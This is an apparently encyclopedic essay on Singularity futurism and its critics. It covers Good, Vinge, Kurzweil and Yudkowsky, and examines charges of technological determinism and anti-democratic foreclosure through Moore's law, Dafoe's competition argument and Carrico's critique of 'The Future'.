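# The democratic critique of Singularity futurism

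## Singularitarianism and the case against it in outline

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change outruns human prediction or control, usually because machines smarter than people have begun to drive it. A Singularitarian expects the Singularity and, in the stricter sense, works to bring it about safely. The idea grew out of speculation by mathematicians and science fiction writers after the Second World War, became the programme of a small movement around 2000, and now appears in the public statements of AI executives. Some critics doubt that such machines are possible. Others object on political grounds that people who forecast the Singularity treat questions the public should decide as already settled.

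### From an argument to a movement

The idea rests on an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, though most writers date the paper to 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The explosion also requires each improvement to make possible, on average, at least one more, or the series eventually stops. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would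 build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Today it is usually called a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task.

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), gave the idea the form in which it spread. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also added to Good's account the claim that our models of the world stop working once greater minds than ours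 drive progress. He thought science fiction writers had already noticed this, since their careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He found the word "singularity" in a remark by John von Neumann from the 1950s, but von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for people who held the idea of the Singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian group that hoped technology would remove limits such as ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wanted the word for a movement. By his own later account, reproduced on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then redefined a Singularitarian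 as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end".

Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian by four principles: having some conception of the Singularity, acting to bring it about, regarding it as a natural event that people cause by technical means, and wanting it for everyone. Someone who hopes to upload his own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind does not meet the last principle. Five looser principles describe the community's outlook, including "Apotheosis", the hope of endless growth for every human being, and "Nonsuppression", a refusal to hold back other people's technologies by force or law. A companion document, *The Plan to Singularity*, sets a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005.

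The movement gained an organisation in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its purpose shifted almost at once. Yudkowsky had been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, but by the April 2001 revision of the *Principles* he was writing that the matter had become more complicated. The problem of "Friendly AI", or how to build a machine that is actually benevolent, became central to his work.

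The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that within a quarter of a century machine intelligence would match human intelligence and then far surpass it, while intelligent nanorobots in human bodies and in the environment would overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, attributes his date of about 2045 largely to an extrapolation from hardware and a guess about how much computation it takes to disrupt human society. The first chapter, online as the Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, defines the Singularity quite differently from Vinge, as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil calls that period neither utopian nor dystopian, although he expects poverty and pollution to be overcome.

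The word "singularity" has at least three meanings: a feedback loop in the design of minds (Good), a horizon past which nobody can predict (Vinge), and a very steep stretch of a curve that one can keep drawing (Kurzweil). Yudkowsky had already objected to the third. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter to a programmers' magazine in which he argued that soaring graphs of processing power were not the historical meaning of the term. Judging by current usage, he lost that argument. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. He was using the word in Kurzweil's sense, since in Vinge's sense nobody could describe the curve.

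### Predicting it, wanting it, working for it

The founding texts of Singularitarianism show that a person can hold the belief, the hope or the commitment to activism without the other two. Critics often treat the three as a single position, but some of their charges apply to only one of them.

Vinge predicted the Singularity but was ambivalent about it. He held that if it can happen, it will, even if frightened governments oppose it, but he admitted he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the most frightening one. He had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but concluded that he could not say so. Even the best future he could design intimidated him, because a mind that grows forever eventually has little in common with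 the person it started as.

Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

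In 2000 Yudkowsky did all three, and he thought the work mattered most. He rejected the older definition of a Singularitarian because it covered people who merely held a belief. He graded effort, giving 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He also distinguished his attitude from fatalism. Destiny, he wrote, is something that will happen regardless of what we do, whereas the Singularity happens because people make it happen. He later campaigned against building superintelligence while still expecting it, so expecting it evidently does not determine whether a person supports it.

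Kurzweil's definition is much less demanding. He uses "singularitarian", in lower case, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they want it or work towards it. The term is still used loosely. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose writer puts the word on his business card, uses it to mean a set of views about the possible emergence of artificial general intelligence. Anyone who calls "Singularitarians" passive or zealous should therefore specify which ones they mean.

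### An older quarrel about the future

People were arguing over who may speak for the future well before Vinge. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim, a refugee from Nazi Germany, coined the word "futurology" in the United States in the 1940s for the systematic study of the future. In its neutral sense, the word means forecasting social and technological futures. Most of the institutions that took up forecasting on a large scale were not the ones Flechtheim had in mind. At the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, analysts developed scenario writing and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several anonymous rounds. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known strategist, wrote scenarios of nuclear war and later, at his own Hudson Institute, scenarios of the year 2000 for government and business. Flechtheim disliked these ties between forecasting and power, and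 subtitled his 1970 book *Futurologie* "the struggle for the future" in German. In the same years, Robert Jungk and Alvin Toffler wanted ordinary citizens to help imagine and choose futures.

Later critics took many of their arguments from two writers of that period. C. S. Lewis, in his 1940s book *The Abolition of Man*, argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power held by some people, who may or may not let others profit from it. Hannah Arendt, in *On Violence*, attacked the growing prestige of "scientifically minded brain trusters" in government. She complained that they did not think, although they boasted of thinking the unthinkable.

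The rhetorician Dale Carrico has done more than any other critic to turn this inheritance against the Singularity. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) uses "futurology" as a hostile term for marketing that passes for foresight. Carrico finds the mainstream variety in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. He calls the extreme variety "superlative" futurism, in which the ordinary hype becomes a promise of transcendence, and he places Singularitarians in this group. He argues that their superintelligence is divine omniscience described in technical terms, much as the promises of superhuman powers and limitless plenty stand in for omnipotence and perfect benevolence. The Singularity interests him mainly as an exaggeration that makes the faults of respectable forecasting easier to see. *Every futurism is retro futurism* (Carrico,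 2016) sums up his objections to the whole field, which concern its corporate politics, its military history and its resemblance to publicity.

This criticism relies on the concept of ideology, a set of beliefs that makes an arrangement serving some people look natural or necessary to everyone. Suppose that a company replaces its clerks with software and its managers explain that technology has made the job obsolete. The managers made a choice from which some people gained and others lost, but they describe it as a natural process. To explain this move, Carrico borrows Roland Barthes's notion of myth as "de-politicized speech", which treats a state of affairs that could be otherwise as if it had to be so. He also uses the geographer David Harvey's idea that people make a fetish of technology when they credit it with an agency that belongs to the humans who build, buy and regulate it. None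 of this requires anyone to lie. A belief that suits the powerful may also be true, so exposing an interest behind a forecast does not refute it.

### The critics

Carrico taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and was once close to the "technoprogressives", people on the left who welcome human enhancement under democratic control. He is not hostile to technology. The motto of his blog, which appears above *Existenz Abstracts on the Transhumanoids* (2013) and his other posts, is "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All". But his tone toward believers is hostile, and he calls them "infantile wish-fulfillment fantasists".

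The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the belief that technology has escaped human control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), and later argued that the design of a machine or system can itself be a political arrangement. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann criticized the habit of starting with a technology that might be possible and ending with consequences that supposedly demand attention now. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, grouped Singularitarianism with six related ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and traced all seven back to eugenics.

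### Five charges

These writers' objections to Singularitarian narratives fall into five groups. The writers do not share a single doctrine, and none of them presents the case in exactly this form.

1. The narratives are determinist. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to the result. It shows most plainly in an inevitability claim, a statement that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. Carrico's main exhibit is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Futurists, he says, have made it into a "destiny engine" that must sooner or later deliver a superhuman AI.

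2. Their "Future" is one group's present values. Forecasters describe as everyone's destination a place that they themselves would like to go, or fear. Carrico contrasts this single projected Future with "futurity", the openness of a present shared by people who disagree.

3. They breed complacency and consumption. A person who trusts that rescue is on the way will wait for it and, while waiting, buy the next device. Carrico sees an unbroken line from late-night advertisements for anti-ageing cream to the hope of living forever in a computer.

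4. They close off democratic choice. Foreclosure is the removal of an option from public decision before the public has considered it. Lawmakers who accept that nobody can stop a technology will discuss how to adapt to it and never reach the question of whether to have it.

5. They distract from real problems with imaginary ones. Carrico gives a series of substitutions: network security and usable software give way to superintelligence and Friendly AI, medical research and access to health care to immortality, and the administration of public welfare to machines that produce unlimited abundance.

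### Which charges can stand alone

The charge of determinism and the charge about values are independent, as Vinge and Yudkowsky illustrate. Vinge declared the Singularity unavoidable but doubted that he would like it, so he was a determinist who was not obviously promoting his own preferences. Yudkowsky denied that the event was fated, yet Apotheosis, with its endless life and unlimited growth of mind, is a very particular idea of what is worth wanting.

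The charge that Singularity futurism makes people complacent usually assumes that those who think the Singularity is inevitable will see no point in effort. This is a guess about psychology, and it could be wrong in both directions. People who are certain the Singularity is coming may work harder to prepare for it, and people who think it only likely may still do nothing because the promised future is appealing. The charge therefore needs evidence about what audiences do, which close reading cannot provide.

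Of the charges against Singularitarianism, the one about democratic choice can be argued on the most grounds. Determinism is the obvious one, since legislators do not vote on what they consider inevitable. But activists who think the outcome is wide open can also narrow public choice, perhaps more effectively. Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that humanity's best chance lay in creating the Singularity as fast as possible. He also warned fellow believers against asking Congress to regulate even nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a planetwide war, because such a law would make it easier to regulate AI. This position is neither fatalistic nor complacent. The more closely a Singularitarian fits Yudkowsky's definition, the weaker the complaints about determinism and complacency become, and the stronger the complaint that a few people are deciding for everyone else.

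Distraction, in its strong form, is the only one of the five charges that depends on superintelligence being imaginary, or at least too remote to deserve the attention. Carrico was confident of this in 2013, when he wrote that Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI than a growing pile of sand was. If he was wrong, the strong form of the charge fails. It could still be true that a real but uncertain danger takes more than its share of attention from harms already under way, though someone would have to measure whether the attention is disproportionate. The other four charges matter more if superintelligence is near, because it is then more important whether the people announcing it have mistaken a choice for something inevitable, and whether anyone else has a say.

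## Technological determinism in Singularity forecasts

Critics who call a Singularity forecast determinist usually accuse its author of two beliefs, which Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, separated in her essay *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008). The first is that technology develops outside society, independently of economic and political forces. The second is that technological change causes social change. Many people hold only the second. For example, a historian can credit the printing press with transforming Europe and still write about the lender who financed Gutenberg and then sued him. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics*, Winner used the term "naive technological determinism" for the combination of both beliefs when it allows no other influence on technology or on society.

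Hardly anyone admits to being a technological determinist. In February 2025, Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the Cornell department where he began his doctorate, known for its close study of how people make technologies, regarded determinism as a straw man. He added that scholars have since called it "a critic's term". Whether the charge fits Kurzweil, Vinge or Yudkowsky depends on which kind of determinism the critic means.

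### Three senses, four uses and a mechanism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of "technological determinism" in an essay for Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). In the norm-based sense, a society lets efficiency or productivity replace ethical and political judgement. Technology then seems to run by itself because people have stopped arguing about what it is for. In the unintended-consequences sense, inventors and lawmakers cannot foresee what a technology will do, so they cannot control its effects even if they chose every step. In the law-like sense, which Bimber called nomological, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave society only one possible course, which neither culture nor politics can change.

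Bimber thought that only the law-like sense should be called technological determinism. He argued that a deterministic theory must explain history by laws or physical conditions instead of human will, and that a technological one must also give technology the decisive part. A society that worships efficiency could stop doing so, and a future that nobody can foresee is not necessarily fixed, so neither counts. Smith traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, but Bimber concluded that even Marx fails this strict test, because in Marx's account of history human needs and drives push technology forward.

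Wyatt distinguished four uses of technological determinism. The justificatory use is employers telling staff that technology has made a reorganisation unavoidable. The descriptive use is scholars identifying determinist thinking in someone else's account, usually in order to reject it. The methodological use is starting with the technologies a society has and seeing how much they explain. The normative use, which draws on Bimber's norm-based sense, is the claim that technical systems have grown so large and complex that they are no longer politically accountable. In a passage that appears in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), Wyatt objects that determinism leaves no room for choice and "absolves us from responsibility" for what we make and use. But she also told her colleagues that despairing of the idea would not make it go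 away.

Neither scheme explains why anyone should find determinism plausible. Dafoe tried to do that in a 2015 paper and again in the 80,000 Hours interview. Writers of the 1960s and 1970s such as Jacques Ellul had credited technology with something close to a will of its own. Later sociologists and historians studied particular inventions in detail and saw only people making decisions. Dafoe thinks they described accurately what was visible at that scale but wrongly dismissed patterns visible only over centuries. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague who correctly notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead but cannot explain why.

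Dafoe's own explanation is military and economic competition. He responds to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that competition "forces us through". A group can adopt a new technology or ignore it, but if one group uses it to gain wealth or force, its neighbours must copy that group or lose resources to it. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are the ones that adopted powerful technologies, whatever their members would have preferred. Most rounds don't require fighting, because people foresee the threat and adapt in advance.

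Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country turned away from firearms for about two centuries and had little contact with the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan began a programme of rapid industrialisation. Historians dispute how completely Japan had given up guns, but it had clearly fallen behind, and foreign power forced it to change. Yet Japan had kept to its choice for some two hundred years, so nobody can predict from competition alone when a technology will arrive. The pressure also varies, and Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. By Bimber's test this is barely determinism, since competition is something people do and can sometimes agree to limit.

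### Four sentences about superintelligence

Much of what sounds determinist in writing about the Singularity is ordinary prediction. The sentences below are similar and could all appear in the same speech.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone will probably build a superintelligence by 2040." | Ordinary forecast | 2040 passes without one |
| "If chips keep improving and no government intervenes, someone will build a superintelligence by 2040." | Conditional prediction | Both conditions hold and nobody builds one |
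| "A country that bans superintelligence research will lose wealth and power to countries that do not." | Claim that stopping would be costly | A country bans it and does not fall behind |
| "Superintelligence is coming, whatever governments decide." | Inevitability claim | Governments decide to stop it and it stops |

A forecaster can be confident that superintelligence will arrive without being a technological determinist. Suppose she gives a worldwide ban a 5 per cent chance, and thinks superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance of arriving without a ban and a 10 per cent chance with one. Her overall forecast is nearly 95 per cent, yet she believes that one political decision could prevent most of the risk or most of the benefit. A determinist might give the same forecast but would say that a ban makes no difference to it.

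In 1962, I. J. Good expected that by 1978 there would be a computer able to design a better computer, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Adam Becker recounts this forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace," a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Because Good gave a date, it was clear by 1979 that he was wrong, whereas a claim that something is inevitable cannot be disproved this way if it has no date.

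People turn other kinds of claims into claims of inevitability without noticing. A conditional prediction becomes one when the speaker drops the "if". A claim that restraint would put a country at a disadvantage becomes one when the speaker assumes, often without saying so, that no country will ever accept that disadvantage. That assumption may be true, but it concerns what governments are willing to do, which a historian of treaties is better placed to judge than an engineer.

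"Whatever governments decide" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no single government could stop the technology, or that all governments acting together could not. Participants in an arms race often cannot quit on their own, even though they could all quit together. A writer who shows the first and asserts the second has left out the political question of whether governments could agree to stop.

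### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His argument starts from the idea that people use each generation of tools to make the next, so "each advance makes it easier to design the next stage" (*The Singularity Is Nearer*, 2024; reviewed at length in Sarosiek, 2025, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*). If the gain at each step is proportional to what people already have, growth is exponential. For example, a dollar that doubles daily is worth $1,024 on the eleventh day, while a dollar a day adds up to $11.

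He adds another feedback, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, so the growth rate itself rises. He estimates that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end.

Kurzweil acknowledges that no single method can sustain exponential growth. Each one follows an S-shaped curve of slow start, rapid growth and exhaustion, after which a new paradigm takes over. He counts five paradigms in computing (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and expects three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He says the overall curve ran smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. He extends it back through writing and agriculture to the first cells, and forward to machines that redesign themselves. Once a computer reaches human intelligence,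 he writes, "it will necessarily soar past it". On this basis he expects the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's argument is weakest where it covers evolution and the whole of human history. He plots milestones such as the first cells, *Homo sapiens*, the car and the Moon landing, and finds the gaps between them shrinking at a steady rate. Becker objects that memory alone would produce this picture. People know a great deal about the last few decades and very little about the seventh century, so any list of memorable events becomes sparser further back in time. If a list has milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and ten years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like rapid acceleration towards the present. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1800 would have found events speeding up towards 1800. Becker also notes that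 Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, and that its biological entries mostly lead up to human beings, as though they were the goal of evolution. Kurzweil answers that fifteen independent lists show the same trend. This helps against a charge of deliberate selection, but not much against Becker's point, because all the compilers lived at roughly the same time.

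The computing data are much better, since they measure a quantity instead of counting memorable events, but they contradict the claim that wars did not affect the curve. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, after which progress was far faster. The war evidently bent the curve upwards, as armed forces paid for machines that could calculate ballistic tables and break codes. A chart that spans a century and many powers of ten also hides short delays. A five-year delay would barely show on it, even though that is as long as a full parliamentary term.

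A more basic problem with the appeal to wars and slumps, such as the First World War and the Great Depression, is that Kurzweil's data include no deliberate attempt to stop computing. A trend that withstood accidents and hardship may still be easy to halt on purpose.

Several critics think the problem is Kurzweil's tone. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, points out that Kurzweil says "will" where a careful forecaster would say "may", and charges him with turning growth that may be temporary and local into a metaphysical principle, which in Horner's view devalues human choice. Sarosiek notes that the 2024 book calls human-level AI inevitable. She reads as a doctrine of faith the dialogue in which a sceptic named Cassandra asks whether machines will really exceed all human capabilities by 2029 and is told "Correct." But the word "will" on its own shows only confidence, and Kurzweil is a determinist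 because he puts biology, furnaces and microchips under one law and derives the future from it.

However, the derivation also relies on claims about politics. In 2001, Kurzweil said that nobody would stop the process because doing so would require repealing capitalism and every trace of economic competition. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt it. Both claims concern what societies would have to give up to stop the process. They may well be right, but a law of evolution that covers the Cambrian period should not depend on capitalism. Kurzweil also thinks some details are still open. He supports restrictions on particular dangerous capabilities and calls for heavy investment in defences against engineered viruses.

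### Moore's law as a hard case

Moore's law is the most impressive evidence for determinism because it held for so long and so exactly. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Becker reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about two million between 1971 and 2014. That is 21 doublings in 43 years, almost exactly one every two years. Dafoe counts Moore's law among the regularities that any theory of technology has to explain, since people could use it to predict the industry's progress years ahead.

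The chip industry could also predict the progress described by Moore's law, and planned for it. In 1987 American chip makers founded a research consortium, Sematech, with about half its money from the Defense Department. In the early 1990s their trade association began publishing a roadmap, which became international later in the decade and ran until 2016. It listed the component sizes manufacturers would need in each coming year, with the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet marked in red. Makers of lenses, chemicals and test equipment designed their products for those dates. Moore said in 1996 that the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

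Keeping to the schedule also became steadily harder. Economists at Stanford and MIT calculated in 2020 that sustaining the doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in 1971. Becker concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns, not the accelerating returns Kurzweil saw in it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that better tools make the next step easier, but it is less fair to Kurzweil's full account, in which growing investment is one of the causes. That account, however, makes the curve depend on companies and legislatures continuing to invest, as well as on physics.

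Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who sits on Intel's board and helped to invent the transistor design now in use, told Becker that whether Moore's law still holds depends on which version is meant. Moore had described both rising numbers of transistors per chip and falling cost per transistor. The cost has risen in recent generations, but the number in a package is still growing exponentially because manufacturers now stack transistors and chips. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so transistors cannot keep shrinking indefinitely. Kurzweil's own law is hard to test against these developments, since he predicted that the integrated circuit would wear out and that three-dimensional designs would follow. His law requires a new paradigm to arrive in time whenever an old one fades, and five past successions do not guarantee a sixth.

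The philosopher Karl Popper gave the general form of this objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law of nature holds everywhere and always, while a trend holds only as long as certain conditions do. Someone who treats a trend as a law overlooks those conditions. Rehak (2025) makes a similar point in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. Statistical projection can work for the weather because physical laws connect its variables. Software that used it to predict the location of crimes, as if they were earthquakes, proved of little use, and in some cases less than one per cent of its predictions were accurate. Rehak overstates the case if he means that social trends are never reliable, because Moore's law was a social trend and engineers were able to rely on it for forty years, partly because they were the people keeping it going.

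Decisions that many people make over a long time can come to look like an outside force. Lewis Mumford wrote in 1934, in a passage that opens The Frailest Thing's *Choice and the Machine*, that people who see no choice in the development of the machine have failed to observe small decisions until their effects bunch together and "seem completely external and impersonal". The historian Leo Marx, whom the same blog discusses, went further and held that technology as such makes nothing happen. (Carrico agrees, and denies that "technology" is one thing at all.)

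Intel could not have slowed down alone without losing to its rivals. Moore's remark about falling behind describes this pressure, which is Dafoe's mechanism at work within a single industry. The industry as a whole could have adopted a slower schedule, and Congress could have declined to pay for Sematech, though foreign firms might then have set the pace. The trend was a collective choice that felt like a necessity to each participant. The belief that technology drives history also helped make the forecast come true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a quotation from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that even if technology does not drive history, the belief that it does has real consequences when influential people hold it.

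Kurzweil replies that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith. He says his forecasts come from data he began collecting as an inventor, because a product has to suit the technology available when it reaches the market. He compares his method to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The semiconductor industry's roadmap also cannot explain all of the progress in computing, which was already fast in the age of relays and vacuum tubes, when no consortium was setting targets.

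The older data show that growth can persist without a central plan, but they are much weaker evidence that it can persist against one. The comparison with a gas fails here because people, unlike molecules, can read forecasts about themselves and agree to behave differently. Becker reports a mixed record for Kurzweil's forecasts. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to return his body to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. He has put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower. This record can justify some trust in his forecasts, particularly about computers, but it does not establish them as laws.

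### Vinge's race

Vinge concluded, without appealing to a law of evolution, that the Singularity will happen if it is possible. He also took seriously the possibility that it isn't, and described in his 1993 essay what people would see in that case. Nobody would manage to automate the writing of complex software, and hardware progress would level off because its design couldn't be automated either. The world would enjoy a golden age of technology, but no machine would ever become conscious.

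The rest of the argument is that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage over rivals, one so compelling that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is the mechanism Dafoe described two decades later, applied here to a single technology.

Vinge's argument from competition is better than Kurzweil's, but it has an obvious difficulty that Vinge partly saw. Competition favours technologies that give their owners an advantage, yet Vinge did not believe that people could keep a superhuman mind confined, so whoever wins the race may gain nothing. Rivals might continue anyway, because Vinge attached the advantage to each small improvement rather than to the final machine. A company that automates a little more of its research this year profits, and so does the next company. Each step can be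 rational for the company that takes it even if everyone dislikes where the steps lead. Whether rivals can recognise the danger in time and agree to stop is an open question, which Vinge dismissed too quickly by assuming that prohibitions only ever let someone else develop the technology first. That is sometimes true when one country prohibits a technology, but he gave no argument about a prohibition by all countries.

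His dates also don't follow from competition, since he took them from trends in hardware. Japan's two centuries of delay show that rivalry only loosely determines when change happens.

Later in the essay, Vinge left more room for choice than his critics tend to mention. He called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but added that people are its initiators and that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". They can set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes more likely than others. Vinge therefore treated the Singularity's arrival as inevitable but left much of its character open.

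Others have reused this structure. The company Mechanize applies it to the automation of all work, and politicians apply it to rivalry with China. Nick Bostrom generalises it in his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible unless scientific effort effectively stops.

### Yudkowsky's project

Yudkowsky once wrote like a determinist. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first put online as a teenager in 1996, he asked what happens to Moore's law when the researchers who improve computers are themselves computers. If doubling computer speed takes two years of research, the machines' first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, when speed becomes infinite in theory.

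The series shows how easily a calculation can be mistaken for an inevitability. Diminishing returns, the critics' usual objection, change the result surprisingly little. The 18-fold rise in research effort over 21 doublings means about 15 per cent more effort for each new doubling. Each interval then shrinks to 57 per cent of the previous one instead of 50, and the total comes to about four years and eight months. But a fixed delay, which a factory or a licensing office can impose, leaves the sum with no finite limit. If each generation of chips takes three months to manufacture however fast its designers think, the intervals never fall below three months. Growth could still be extremely fast, but it would not become infinite on any date.

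Yudkowsky had abandoned this manner, at least when discussing the Singularity, by the time of the *Singularitarian Principles* in 2000. He rejects fatalism there, which leaves little basis for the charge of determinism. Critics who still make that charge are probably attributing Kurzweil's attitude to the whole movement.

*The Plan to Singularity* is still partly determinist. In it, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology, and the war he expected it to bring, as already on the way. He proposed building superintelligence first rather than preventing nanotechnology, so he thought people could influence only the order in which the two technologies arrived. People now call this strategy differential technological development, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Dafoe illustrates it with the seat belt, which somebody could in principle have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but doubts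 how often it can work. It requires finding two technologies that are both within reach and foreseeing the consequences of each well enough to choose between them. Yudkowsky claimed both kinds of knowledge in 2000, but changed his mind about the consequences within a year or so.

### Who is a determinist

In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin argue that technological and social determinism lie on a continuum. The Singularity's founding authors fall at different points along it. Kurzweil is nearest the technological end. He is the only one who offers a law, and his view of whether and roughly when machines will surpass people comes close to determinism in Bimber's law-like sense. Vinge is a determinist of Dafoe's sort, though he left open whether the Singularity is possible. Good made a forecast and a conditional prediction. In 2000, Yudkowsky was a determinist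 about nanotechnology and an activist about superintelligence.

Bimber's unintended-consequences sense of technological determinism fits Vinge better than the law-like sense, because Vinge's "opaque wall" is a claim that people cannot foresee what follows the Singularity. Kurzweil, by contrast, confidently describes life in the 2040s. Critics who accuse both men of believing in a fixed future therefore misread Vinge.

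Wyatt's justificatory use of determinism does not depend on what any of these writers believed. An executive who cites Kurzweil's curve to explain why his company cannot slow down is using determinism as an excuse, and would be even if Kurzweil had hedged every sentence. This use worries the critics most. In Dafoe's summary, they argue that talking about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) as simply on its way deprives citizens of the power to imagine it differently. Dafoe answers that giving people "a naive model of what's possible" does not help them, because they will spend their effort where structural constraints are strongest. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if competition makes a technology hard to refuse, citizens who want to refuse it have to find out which competitors could bind one another, and on what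 terms.

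## "The Future" as one group's present values

Carrico argues in his 2013 essay that "The Future" is only one group's present values. He starts from the point that correctly predicting what competition will produce does not show that anyone should want it. He reaches his conclusion through several separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

### From technologies to "The Future"

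Carrico begins by denying that technology in general exists. There are only particular artefacts and techniques, which people invent, fund, repair, regulate, misuse and throw away. Some fields advance quickly while others stall, so in his view it makes no sense to say that technology is accelerating. Likewise, someone who wants more vaccines and fewer face-recognition cameras is neither for nor against technology. People also stop noticing techniques once they are used to them. Carrico quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio's joke that technology means "anything invented since you turned 13". Clothes, farmland and language are products of human skill, yet hardly anyone means them when talking about technology.

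He treats progress in the same way. Progress is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends. His examples include schooling that raises exam marks but weakens a critical and sociable disposition, and cosmetic surgery that brings a face closer to current celebrity taste but makes it less individual. A futurist can call either an "enhancement", but the word means little until someone says whom the change benefits, what it is for and what is given up for it.

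According to Carrico, futurists avoid saying that "The Future" they describe reflects their own present values. They either present their aims as neutral, as if nobody could disagree, or declare the outcome inevitable, which makes disagreement seem pointless. One of his examples is Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, who in 2012 called climate change an engineering problem with an engineering solution. Tillerson did not say who would pay for the solution, who would control it, or whether people whose homes flood in the meantime would accept the delay.

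Hiding a group's aims behind talk of The Future shuts out people who want something else, because they then look like stragglers rather than opponents with a case. Carrico compares The Future to "a funhouse mirror" in which a group sees its own present, with its wishes and fears enlarged.

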